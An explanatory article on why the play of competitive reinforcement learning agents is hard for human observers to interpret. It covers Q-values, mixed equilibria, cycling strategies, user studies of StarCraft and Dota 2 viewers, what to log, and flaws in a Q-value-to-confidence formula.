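# Explaining the competitive behaviour of reinforcement learning agents to human observers

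## Why the play of a learned competitor is hard to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using numerical rewards as feedback. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players of chess, Go, poker and Stratego. Training produces such a program's strategy as millions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody writes it down. People who watch the program win can follow every move and still have little idea what the moves are meant to achieve or what it will do next, and the engineers who trained it often understand little more.

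### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that plays the game, and the game is its environment. At each step the game is in some state, which might include the position of the pieces, the score and whose turn it is. The agent takes an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines its action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and describes the goal of learning as finding a policy that maximises the expected total reward.

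A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Most agents discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so Q(s, a) is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps after the next reward counts for about 0.37. In Q-learning, the classic method, the agent moves its estimate slightly after every action, towards the reward it just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state. Other methods adjust the policy directly and estimate only how good each state is, so anyone who wants Q-values for the agent's moves has to compute them separately.

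In game theory, a game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its expected reward by changing only its own policy. A mixed strategy is a policy that gives several actions a positive probability. Most of the agents below learned by self-play, meaning that they trained against copies or earlier versions of themselves, or against other agents that were also learning.

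The video game Pong illustrates most of these difficulties. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained a separate Q-learning network to control each paddle. Each network took the screen as input and chose among four actions (up, down, stand still, fire). The player who put the ball past the other paddle received +1, and the opponent received −1. The Q-values fell for the player the ball was approaching and rose for the opponent, as they should. But Q-values are only estimates, and these were too optimistic. Both networks predicted positive reward in most situations, which cannot be correct for both players in a zero-sum game.

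### What an explanation adds to a replay

An observer is a person who watches the agent and wants to understand it, whether as a spectator, opponent, analyst or developer. Observers mostly ask about the agent's tendencies and motives. Tendencies are regularities in what the agent does across many states or matches. A motive here is an outcome whose expected value explains the agent's choice, and the term does not imply that the agent has feelings.

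Pong provides an example of both a tendency and a motive. Tampuu and colleagues found that agents trained with competitive rewards learned to put the ball back into play quickly after a point. When the researchers changed the rewards so that both players lost a point for every lost ball, the same kind of network learned to delay the serve. Fast serving is a tendency, which an observer could find by timing the serves in enough footage. Finding the motive also requires looking at the agent's Q-values and rewards. In the competitive game, the server's Q-value rose slightly as soon as the ball was in motion, so expected points explain the fast serve. In the cooperative game, play could only lead to lost points, which explains the delay.

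A replay shows the actions an agent took, but not the alternatives it passed over, what it expected from each, or whether its choice was typical. Supplying this information seems to help people. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) generated summaries of what groups of agents did, along with answers to "When", "Why Not" and "What" queries, and participants who received them answered questions about the agents more accurately. Those agents worked together on shared tasks, though. Competition adds problems that can mostly be avoided in cooperative settings, beginning with what a Q-value means.

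### One state, several sets of values

Suppose two players, Row and Column, play one round of a zero-sum game, choosing at the same time. Row picks A or B, and Column picks Left or Right. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column receives the negative of each.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays B | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Then Row earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average from A, and −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q from B. The two are equal at q = 0.4, where each gives Row 0.2. Similarly, if Row plays A with probability p, Row earns 3p − 1 on average against Left and 1 − 2p against Right, so Column does equally well with either move at p = 0.4. In the game's only equilibrium, therefore, Row plays A 40% of the time, Column plays Left 40% of the time, and Row earns an average of 0.2 a round.

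Suppose an observer sees Row play A and asks why. The Q-values are 0.2 for both A and B, so they don't explain the choice. But Row's play isn't arbitrary. If Row always chose A, Column would soon always choose Right, and Row would lose a point every round. Always choosing B would do no better against Left. The 40/60 mix secures an average of 0.2 per round whatever Column does. This guarantee is a good reason to play the mix, but it applies to the policy as a whole and doesn't explain any single move.

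An agent's Q-values do not contain the probabilities with which it should play each action at equilibrium. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) analyses a standard model of learning in which each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a positive number that sets how much the agent explores. If both Q-values are 0.2, this rule gives 50/50 for any T, but the equilibrium needs 40/60. Brown and colleagues describe the same problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the stakes whenever someone plays scissors. The best policy is rock 40%, paper 40%, scissors 20%. Under that policy every action is worth exactly zero, so a program that looks one move ahead and compares values cannot recover the percentages. They write that "the value of an action may depend on the probability it is chosen".

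Then there is the opponent. Let Column drift from the equilibrium, and Row's values change although nothing in the state has.

| How often Column plays Left | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% (equilibrium) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Against a Column player who goes Left 60% of the time, A is better than B by one point. An agent that learned its Q-values at the equilibrium would still show 0.2 for both moves in that match. These values accurately explain why the agent moved as it did, but they wrongly rate A and B as equal against this opponent.

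Ataraxos, the Stratego program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), beat the game's most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Before each move, it simulates the candidate moves, using its own network to play both sides, and averages the results. The paper points out that these averages approximate self-play values whoever the actual opponent is. An explanation based on them therefore describes how well a move does against Ataraxos itself. Such an explanation may still be worth giving if it states which opponents its values assume.

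Ataraxos also randomises heavily. It samples the starting arrangement of its 40 pieces from one network and draws each move from a probability distribution. An observer who sees a piece advance in one game and stay put in the same position in the next may look for a difference between the two positions that does not exist. Sokota and colleagues chose a series as long as 20 games partly because strong Stratego involves so much randomisation that competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. A single game is weak evidence of who is stronger, and probably weaker evidence of what an agent tends to do.

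### Hidden information, late rewards and forced moves

In many games, unlike chess, the players and the audience don't all see the same information. Sokota and colleagues explain that the value of a move in such games depends not only on the play that follows it but also on the policies that the players used, and would have used in other circumstances, up to and including the time of the decision. Those policies determine what each side can infer about what the other is hiding. In poker, for example, a raise with a weak hand makes money only if the same player also raises with strong ones, so an accurate explanation of the raise has to include how the player would have played other hands.

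The audience may know less about the state of a game than either player. Brown and colleagues give the example of two players who roll two dice each and leave one in view. Each player knows both of their own dice and one of their opponent's, which leaves six possibilities. Someone who sees only the dice on display faces 36. Replays often create the opposite problem by revealing everything. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players see only the cells they own and the cells next to them. A viewer with the full map may watch an army go around the enemy through unseen territory and strike an undefended base, and credit the agent with knowledge it did not have. The attack may have been a good guess, and it may also have followed a feint, which the rules of the game reward.

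An explanation needs some record of what the agent had grounds to believe when it moved. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such a record for agents built on language models, which can state their beliefs in words. They found systematic mismatches between what the agents said, what they believed and what they did. Agents that learned from rewards alone usually don't state their beliefs, so the analyst has to work out what they believe some other way.

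Generals.io also shows that an agent's moves are hard to explain when its reward comes only at the end of the game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent that won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and finished first in ten weekly standings in a row. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end of a game, which lasted about 730 turns on average. Suppose the agent spends 40 or 50 units to take a castle, which then produces new units for the rest of the game. A commentator would say that it took the castle for the production, and would likely be right, but the agent receives no reward for castles. The castle's value to the agent appears only as a small change in its estimated chance of winning, mixed in with every other consideration. Saying that the agent acted to win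 is correct for every move, so it doesn't help an observer understand any particular one.

Some designers also reward the agent for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, which gives observers named quantities to refer to. The previous best learned agent for Generals.io was trained this way. Straka and colleagues trained their agent without reward shaping, so observers have no such quantities to use. They looked for readable structure inside the network and found little. Most of the attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on, had no clear interpretation.

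They also report that many positions in self-play come from games already decided, where no move is much better or worse than another. They discarded the three quarters of their training samples in which the choice of move mattered least, and this did not weaken the agent. An observer could reasonably set such positions aside too. How an agent plays a won or lost position is weak evidence about its goals, because almost any move would have worked about as well.

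A move can also have no motive behind it because the rules left no alternative. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, a player must either beat the combination on the table or pass, so someone who holds nothing higher has to pass. An agent may therefore look cautious if all its passes are counted. If it passed on 60 turns out of 100, but had no legal alternative on 50 of those 60, it had a real choice on 50 turns and passed on 10 of them. That rate of 20% looks more like eagerness. Chef's Hat, a card game discussed in a later section, restricts what a player may put down in a similar way.

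Competitive Stratego rules forbid a piece to cross the same boundary between two squares on more than three consecutive turns, and they limit how long one side may chase the other's pieces. A piece that suddenly breaks off a pursuit may have reached one of these limits. To a spectator who does not know the rules, this looks like a change of plan, and the spectator cannot tell otherwise from the board alone because the limits depend on earlier moves.

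### Styles that beat one another in a cycle

In many games, overall strength only partly explains why a style of play wins. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game non-transitive if it has three policies where the first beats the second and the second beats the third, but the first does not beat the third. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games splits into two components. In the transitive component, each agent has a rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings gives the result. In the cyclic component, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

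Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, measured non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, in nine games that people play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about a thousand agents by varying a search program's depth and random seed, then recorded how each agent did against every other. The results had the shape of a spinning top, because cycles were largest among agents of middling strength and shrank towards the strongest and the weakest. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape by counting rock-paper-scissors triples in chess games from two online servers. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, reports non-transitivity among successive agents from a single self-play run.

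The explanation "it attacks early because attacking early wins" is therefore incomplete unless the observer specifies the opponents. An observer's judgement also depends on which opponents they have seen. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks plainly inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet.

The spinning-top shape helps somewhat, because the agents that need explaining are usually strong and cycles are narrowest near the top. But even in Go on a 3×3 board, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the strongest play needed some variety of styles. In Blotto, a game of dividing troops among battlefields, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing with skill. Blotto is mainly a game for theorists, and the paper treats it as an exception to the pattern found in games people play for fun. But other competitive tasks, such as bidding in an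 auction, may resemble Blotto as much as chess.

### A strategy that need not settle

When both players are learning, cycles among styles can occur over time as each adapts to the other. In the earlier game between Row and Column, if Column plays Left 60% of the time, action A is better for Row, so Row shifts towards A. Once Row plays A more than 40% of the time, Right is better for Column, so Column shifts towards Right. When Left falls below 40%, B becomes better for Row, and Row shifts to B. When A falls below 40%, Column returns to Left, and the cycle can start again. Each shift improves a player's results against the opponent's current play, but neither player makes lasting progress.

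Theorists have described this chase for several learning rules. One is replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which actions that do better than average become more frequent. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes play under this rule as circling an equilibrium of fully mixed strategies at a constant distance. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) reports Bailey and Piliouras's finding that players who use the popular multiplicative weights algorithm instead drift away from such an equilibrium, towards strategies that are hardly mixed. *Agentic Markets* (2025) gives a small game in which gradient learners that start near the 50/50 equilibrium also spiral outwards.

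For learning rules of the type that Bailey and Piliouras examined, the average of each player's strategies over all of training still approaches an equilibrium. This can mislead an analyst who pools the games from an entire run of Row and Column, because the pooled data may show a 40/60 mix that no version of Row ever played.

Learning agents do sometimes settle into an equilibrium. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) proves that a family of learning rules reaches equilibrium in repeated zero-sum games, even when the two players learn at different speeds or from different information. The family includes fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's record so far. But some games have many equilibria, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that, under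 certain conditions, the recorded frequencies of a player's actions approach the set of equilibria without ever settling on one. This may not matter for playing strength, but it makes the agent's habits harder to describe because they keep shifting.

Guarantees that learning will converge are weaker outside strictly zero-sum games. Hussain and Belardinelli studied when Q-learning converges by averaging over many randomly drawn games. In highly competitive games, a little exploration was enough. Agents needed more exploration to avoid cycles or chaos as the games moved further from perfect competition, and dense connections between many agents made convergence harder. Their theory is exact only as the number of actions goes to infinity, but their experiments with small games agreed with it.

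People who build strong agents know about this and try to counter it. Sokota and colleagues describe the undamped dynamics of self-play under hidden information as "cyclical, divergent, or chaotic", and they damp them by tying the size of each update to the strength of a term that keeps the policy random. When they weakened that term too quickly, the agent improved fast, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Straka and colleagues average the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training steps and use the averaged network for play. After the early stage of training, it beat the latest version of the network in every comparison, by an average of 65 Elo points (Elo is the rating scale used in chess). They suggest that the averaged network retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. The network being trained and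 the network people play against are therefore different players, and an explanation of one does not automatically apply to the other.

The most direct evidence on how fast a policy changes comes from agents with no learning opponent. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the top-rated action in each state before and after one network update in Q-learning agents playing Atari games. In a typical run, it changed in about 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was a thousand. In Pong, late in training, when the score had long stopped improving, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the mechanism, in which an update on one small batch of experience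 also alters the network's output for states outside the batch.

These figures do not transfer directly to competitors, because they concern only the top-rated action. That action can flip when two Q-values are nearly equal, while a policy that outputs probabilities may change only slightly. There is still reason to expect the problem to be at least as bad in games with mixed equilibria. Schaul and colleagues found less churn with an algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best actions, and in a mixed equilibrium that gap is zero, as it was for A and B.

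An explanation of the form "in this position the agent prefers A" may therefore hold for one saved version of the agent and fail for the version saved an hour later, even if both win equally often. Tampuu and colleagues saved both Pong networks after each of their 50 rounds of training. With snapshots like these, an analyst can at least check whether an explanation also holds for neighbouring versions.

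## Choosing what to explain and what to record

An observer usually wants to know one of five things about an agent: why it made a particular move, what it is trying to achieve, what it usually does, how it will respond to the observer's own play, or where it fails. The table lists the kind of answer each question requires and what an analyst needs to produce it.

| Question | Kind of answer | Access needed |
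|---|---|---|
| Why this move? | A comparison with the other legal moves at that moment | Value estimates or move probabilities; the network itself, to find out which parts of the input mattered |
| What is it playing for? | The outcomes whose expected value accounts for its choices | Value estimates and the rewards used in training; recordings alone support only a guess |
| What does it usually do? | A rate over many comparable situations | Recorded matches |
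| How will it answer me? | A prediction that depends on the observer's move | Matches against similar opponents, or a copy of the agent to try moves on |
| Where does it fail? | A type of situation in which it repeatedly does badly | Recorded matches to find candidates, and a copy of the agent to test them |

Outsiders often have only recordings of an agent's matches. Saulières distinguishes model-agnostic methods, which treat the agent as a black box, from model-specific ones, which work only for a certain type of policy. Even a model-agnostic method may need more than recordings, because the analyst may have to run the agent on positions that never came up. Someone who asks "what would it have done if I had attacked earlier?" wants a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened under different circumstances. Recordings can help only if somebody did attack earlier in a similar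 position. Saulières notes that explainable reinforcement learning has relatively few counterfactual methods.

### What commentators explain and what viewers ask

The most detailed studies of observers' questions come from a group at Oregon State University. They used StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and fight over a map that each can only partly see. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied the game's professional commentators, known as shoutcasters, who have to guess what their audience would like to ask. They took the commentary on ten professional tournament games by 16 commentators working in pairs, removed the jokes, and sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question each answered.

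For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) recruited 20 students who had played StarCraft for at least ten hours and were not studying computer science. The students worked in pairs, and each pair watched a 16-minute replay that they could pause and rewind. The researchers told them that one player was an unfinished AI, although both were human professionals. Each pair tried to make sense of the supposed AI's decisions and wrote down the events that seemed critical to the result. The researchers then classified the 202 questions the participants had asked aloud.

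| Type of question | Commentators' explanations | Viewers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, or what is the state of the game? | 595 (58%) | 148 (73%) |
| What could happen? | 376 (37%) | 16 (8%) |
| How should one play? | 233 (23%) | 9 (4%) |
| Was that a good move? | 112 (11%) | 8 (4%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 (3%) | 14 (7%) |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 (1%) | 7 (3%) |

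The commentators' percentages add up to more than 100 because one explanation could answer several questions. Two pairs of viewers asked 140 of the 202 questions, but the other eight pairs also asked mostly "what" questions. Of their 62 questions, 45 were of this type and only 5 asked why or why not.

These results surprised both teams, because earlier work on other kinds of software had found that users asked "why" most often. Part of the difference probably comes from how the questions were classified. "What" covered anything about the state of the game, including "What the hell was that?", which is close to asking for a reason. Some viewers also expressed puzzlement as a statement, such as saying it was interesting that the AI still hadn't taken a certain resource. And viewers could only ask a partner who knew no more than they did.

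Viewers' expectations probably matter more. About half of their "why" and "why not" questions came after something unexpected happened or something expected did not. Two pairs who described the play as standard asked none. A learned agent with an unfamiliar style should therefore prompt more of these questions than a human professional.

*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) examines this using games DeepMind released by AlphaStar, a learned agent that beat two professionals 5–0 each. The study covers the live commentary and later replay analyses by the commentator Artosis and by MaNa, one of the beaten players. Artosis began his analysis with a written list of questions. He wanted to know why AlphaStar's high worker counts were good or bad, whether there were patterns in how it won, and how versions that seemed weak at basic skills had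 won at all.

AlphaStar's worker counts show how much an expert can learn from replays. Players had long agreed that about 16 workers should mine minerals at each base, but AlphaStar often had more than 20. The commentators first treated this as an oddity, then began to wonder if human players had been building too few. Artosis checked the income figures repeatedly and found that the extra workers did increase income. He suggested that they also made raids less damaging, or that AlphaStar was building them in advance for its next base. Penney and colleagues point out that such reasoning explains why anyone might build extra workers, which may differ from why AlphaStar did. An analyst with access to AlphaStar's value estimates could at least check whether an extra worker raised those estimates more when a raid was likely.

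### How much explanation people can use during a match

Commentators rarely explain why something happens. Dodge and colleagues suggested three possible reasons: the audience may already know, the audience may not have time to take in the answer, or the commentators may not have time to work it out. Often the commentators instead described what was happening and then what might happen next, leaving knowledgeable listeners to infer the reason.

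Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021), in *Wait, But Why?*, tested these possibilities with 111 players of another strategy game, Dota 2. All of them watched the same ten-minute clip with commentary. One group saw only the clip, while the other two could also click on a map to open texts about 12 events. One of these two groups got short summaries of what had happened, averaging 22 words, and the other got explanations of why, written by expert players and averaging 75 words.

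| Group | Correct answers out of 7 | Reported effort (scale of 1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary only | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Short "what" texts | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Longer "why" texts | 4.64 | 6.20 |

Only two of the differences were statistically significant. The "what" group remembered more than the commentary-only group, and the "why" group reported more effort than the commentary-only group. Robertson and colleagues conclude that informed viewers benefit from explanations but lack the capacity to process reasons in real time. However, their experiment can't separate the effect of the type of explanation from that of its length, and the quiz tested only whether viewers knew which player had done something, so knowing the reasons could hardly help. The experiment supports keeping live explanations short, but it provides little evidence about whether viewers who read the reasons understood the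 players better.

The questions in an experiment also limit what it can show about agents. In Boggess and colleagues' study of cooperating agents, "what" meant which tasks could come next, so participants had to make predictions. The researchers suggest their explanations worked better than the baseline partly because the baseline described each agent separately and left out how the agents affected one another. Someone who asks how an agent will respond to their own move also needs information about such effects.

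### Where observers look, and what they miss

The commentators' searches followed a routine. Throughout the match they kept on screen a list of everything under construction. They often opened the list of units when a fight was about to start, and sometimes checked the losses when it ended. They looked at measures of performance much less often than at what the players were doing and could see. Commentators switched to a single player's view of the map 36 times, 29 of them to check what that player's scouts had discovered. Dodge and colleagues recommend that explanation systems prioritise what the agent is doing and has seen over performance scores.

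The student viewers found the search harder. They took 21 to 61 minutes to go through the 16-minute replay, and still missed events that mattered to them. Eight of the ten pairs marked building new bases as critical, but only one pair noted all eight new bases. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the misses to distractions, eight of which involved units that were fighting or looked about to fight. Some pairs missed a new base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects on the map. Viewers also largely stopped noting scouting once the fighting began, although the scouting continued. A system that only answers questions would leave out such events, because observers can't ask about something they haven't noticed.

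More recent work lets observers search an agent's behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares ASQ-IT, a tool that finds video clips matching a description, with HIGHLIGHTS, which supplies a ready-made summary. Participants had to work out what triggered a change in the agent's behaviour. After two videos, four of five HIGHLIGHTS participants had guessed the trigger, compared with two of eight ASQ-IT participants. But of the five ASQ-IT participants who identified it at some point, four confirmed it by searching for further cases. The samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with using summaries to suggest a tendency and searches to check it.

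### What to record

Many of these questions come up only after a match, when it may be too late to collect the data. A StarCraft replay, for example, contains the players' actions but not an agent's value estimates or action probabilities. A log for later explanation should contain at least the following.

| Record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Agent's exact version and settings | To avoid merging the habits of different policies |
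| Opponent's identity and version | To tell a general habit from a response to one opponent |
| Complete game state, and each player's view of it | To judge a move by what the agent could know |
| Legal moves | To separate choices from forced moves |
| Probability and value of every legal move, including those rejected | To compare the chosen move with its alternatives |
| Random seeds and the results of random draws | To reproduce the match and to recognise chance variation |

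AlphaStar shows why the version matters. Most human players in that type of match block the entrance to their base with buildings, but AlphaStar rarely did. When it built such a wall against MaNa, after two games without one, he said, "I don't see any tendencies." Penney and colleagues point out that DeepMind used the name AlphaStar for five different networks. MaNa may have been looking for consistent habits across games played by different networks.

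The log should record which opponent each value assumes. If the agent computes no Q-values, an analyst can estimate them later by playing out the alternatives, provided the developers have saved the network. For an agent like Ataraxos, which averages simulated games before each move, the log should also keep the original averages, because new simulations may produce different ones.

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Rerunning the program with the same seed should reproduce the match, but a change of software or hardware can prevent this, so it is safer to store the outcomes as well. An analyst can also use seeds for counterfactuals, playing out two different moves with the same seeds so that less of the difference between the results comes from luck.

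In many games, recording the value and probability of every legal move takes little space. For a match of 700 turns with 100 legal moves each, storing both numbers at four bytes apiece takes 560,000 bytes, or about half a megabyte. StarCraft has too many possible combinations of units, commands and targets to list, so developers would have to record only the chosen action and a sample of likely alternatives.

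### What an opponent can learn from an explanation

In a contest, the opponent may read the explanation too. How much this harms the agent depends on what the explanation reveals. Consider a simplified poker game with a pot of 1 unit. The agent is equally likely to receive a strong hand, which always wins, or a weak hand, which always loses. It can bet 1 unit or show its cards without betting. If it bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. Because the pot is fixed, the game can be treated as zero-sum.

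At equilibrium, the agent bets all its strong hands and bluffs with half of its weak ones, and the opponent calls half the time. Suppose the agent publishes this policy. An opponent who always folds gives up the pot on three quarters of the deals, so the agent averages 0.75 units per deal. Against an opponent who always calls, the agent wins 2 units on half the deals and loses 1 on a quarter of them, also averaging 0.75. The opponent can't do better by mixing the two.

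| What the opponent knows | Opponent's best reply | Agent's average per deal |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium policy | Any mix of calling and folding | 0.75 |
| Also whether the agent will bluff if its next hand is weak | Call if it will, fold if it won't | 0.50 |
| Also the agent's cards | Call bluffs, fold to strong hands | 0.25 |
| That the agent always bluffs with weak hands | Always call | 0.50 |

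In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average result, which an opponent can't lower by reading the policy. This is why Row's 40/60 mix in the earlier example was safe to publish. However, weak opponents often make mistakes that earn an agent more than this minimum, and a published policy might help them make fewer. The guarantee also doesn't generally hold in games with more than two players or partly shared interests. Most strong agents only approximate an equilibrium, so a complete description of the policy could help opponents find its weaknesses.

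The last row of the table describes an exploitable habit. An agent that always bluffs still averages 0.75 against an opponent who calls half the time, but it does worse once the opponent discovers the habit. Some of AlphaStar's habits may have been exploitable in this way. MaNa got it to march its whole army back and forth across the map by harassing it with a single transport ship. After studying 11 games, Artosis concluded that AlphaStar had most trouble with ramps and with a spell that blocks them, although its willingness to charge up ramps had also won it games. Developers need to know about such weaknesses and can look for them through structured reviews, but a report of what they find would be just as useful to the next opponent.

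Delaying an explanation until a deal is over keeps the cards and random draws in that deal hidden during play. Opponents can exploit a habit until the developers retrain the agent, so the developers may want longer restrictions on the part of a report that describes habits.

Live displays can also give away hidden information by accident. If a broadcast shows the agent's estimated chance of winning, the number may jump when the agent picks up a strong hand, and an opponent who can see the screen learns roughly what the agent holds. The broadcaster can delay the number or show an average over all the hands the agent might hold, weighted by how likely each is given what the opponent has already seen. If the agent's policy is public, the opponent could in principle work out that average, so showing it reveals nothing about the actual cards.

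## Turning the agent's value estimates into a running account of a match

A live account of a match can use numbers the agent already computes. For an agent trained by Q-learning, these are the Q-values, and the simplest display plots them during the match. Some researchers have converted Q-values into a chance of success or into a mood.

### Q-values during a rally

Tampuu and colleagues plotted the Q-values of both Pong players during a rally. At one point the ball is rising fast toward the right player, who is unlikely to reach it, and the left player's value is high. The left player's value drops when the ball changes direction. Near the end, both values change when the ball is bound to go out of play. The swings are larger when the ball is faster, possibly because a player then has less time to recover from a bad position.

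A well-trained agent's value estimate still falls when the ball comes towards it. The researchers attribute this to random moves during training. At least 5% of the agents' moves were random, so that they would keep trying new things. In the games used to measure behaviour, only 1% were random, so the curves may exaggerate the danger in a match between trained agents.

The movement of the curves is more informative than their height, because both networks were too optimistic and predicted close to +0.5 in most situations. A spectator who reads +0.5 as "this player is ahead" will conclude that both players are ahead. The gap between the two curves is a better guide than the height of either one, provided both networks overestimate by similar amounts. Q-learning is prone to this error because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high. Tampuu and colleagues suggest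 Double Q-learning, a variant designed to reduce the bias.

A single curve per player also leaves out the values of the moves the agent rejected. Even with those added, the numbers are in units of discounted reward, which mean little to most people.

### From a Q-value to a chance of success

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, proposed that robots should justify an action by its probability of success. They compared three ways of estimating it. The first stores every action taken in every state and calculates how often each one belonged to a successful run, which takes a lot of memory. The second learns a separate set of values alongside the Q-values, using a signal of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. The third, which they call introspection, calculates the probability from the Q-value alone.

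The derivation starts from a task with a single reward, R, at the end. If the agent will certainly collect R and the discount factor γ applies n times on the way, then

Q ≈ R × γⁿ, and therefore n ≈ log_γ(Q/R).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, a Q-value of 0.729 means that n is 3. Cruz and colleagues then divide n by 2 × log_γ(10) and add 1. The division changes the base of the logarithm to 10, so γ drops out:

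confidence = ½ × log₁₀(Q/R) + 1.

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. In tasks where actions sometimes misfire, the result is also multiplied by 1 − σ, where σ measures how unreliable the actions are.

The first half of the derivation gives a distance to the reward but doesn't convert it into a probability. For that step, Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm, the ½ and the 1 so that the curve would resemble the results of their other two methods. The curve did resemble them in a test where a simulated robot learned to cross six rooms without leaving through the wrong door. For the three actions available in the first room, the formula's mean squared error against the remembered success rates was between 0.0065 and 0.0095, or a typical error of 8 to 10 percentage points. The separately learned values had larger mean squared errors, between 0.011 and 0.018.

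That is good agreement for one small task, but there is no reason to expect the formula to fit a competitive game, where a player may be close to the end and still likely to lose. If R is 1, the agent gets nothing for losing, and there is no discounting, then Q is already the probability of winning and needs no conversion. Applying the formula distorts that probability.

| Actual chance of winning | Confidence shown |
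|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

In a game between four equal players, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, but the display would show each at 0.70. The displayed chances would add up to 2.8 wins per game. The display also understates the most important changes. A player whose chance of winning falls from 100% to 50% loses 0.15 on this scale, while one whose chance falls from 10% to 1% loses 0.50.

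With discounting, the number reflects both the chance of winning and the time left. At γ = 0.9, a certain win with n = 13 has a Q-value of 0.254, and the display again shows 0.70. The same number can therefore describe a player who cannot lose and one who will probably lose on the next move. The number also depends on γ, a training setting that spectators never see, so a certain win with n = 10 appears as 0.77 if γ is 0.9 and as 0.98 if γ is 0.99.

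The formula never changes the ranking of the moves, so it can still show which one the agent rated highest. But spectators will remember the percentages rather than the ranking, which could be shown without them.

The numbers given to users can easily mislead. In a trial with a physical robot, the user heard either that an action had a Q-value of 0.744 or that it had a 95.8% probability of reaching the table. With R = 1, however, the formula converts 0.744 to 93.6%. Cruz and colleagues describe this trial as a proof of concept and call for more experiments with people.

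In a task where a simulated robot arm sorted six objects, the Q-value of grabbing an object ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 during training, which the researchers converted into a chance of success of about 50% to 60%. These percentages fit R = 3, the total reward for a perfect run. With R = 1, the same formula would give 70% to 83%. The network's last layer was a softmax, which makes all outputs positive and forces them to add up to 1. With four actions, an untrained network gives each of them about 0.25, the bottom of the reported range, so the formula could give an untrained robot a nearly even chance of sorting everything correctly.

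### When the Q-values are negative

A logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, but Q-values in competitive games are often negative because many games give −1 for a loss. An even position in such a game has a Q-value of 0, which the formula can't convert either.

Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, add a step that rescales the Q-values first. For each state, they take the highest and lowest Q-values observed for any action, Qmax and Qmin, and compute

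Q′ = (Q − Qmin) × (R − b) / (Qmax − Qmin),

where b is a small positive constant. They then apply the confidence formula to Q′. The stated aim is to place every value above 0 and no higher than R, but the printed formula sends the lowest value to exactly 0, which still has no logarithm. Adding b to the result would solve this.

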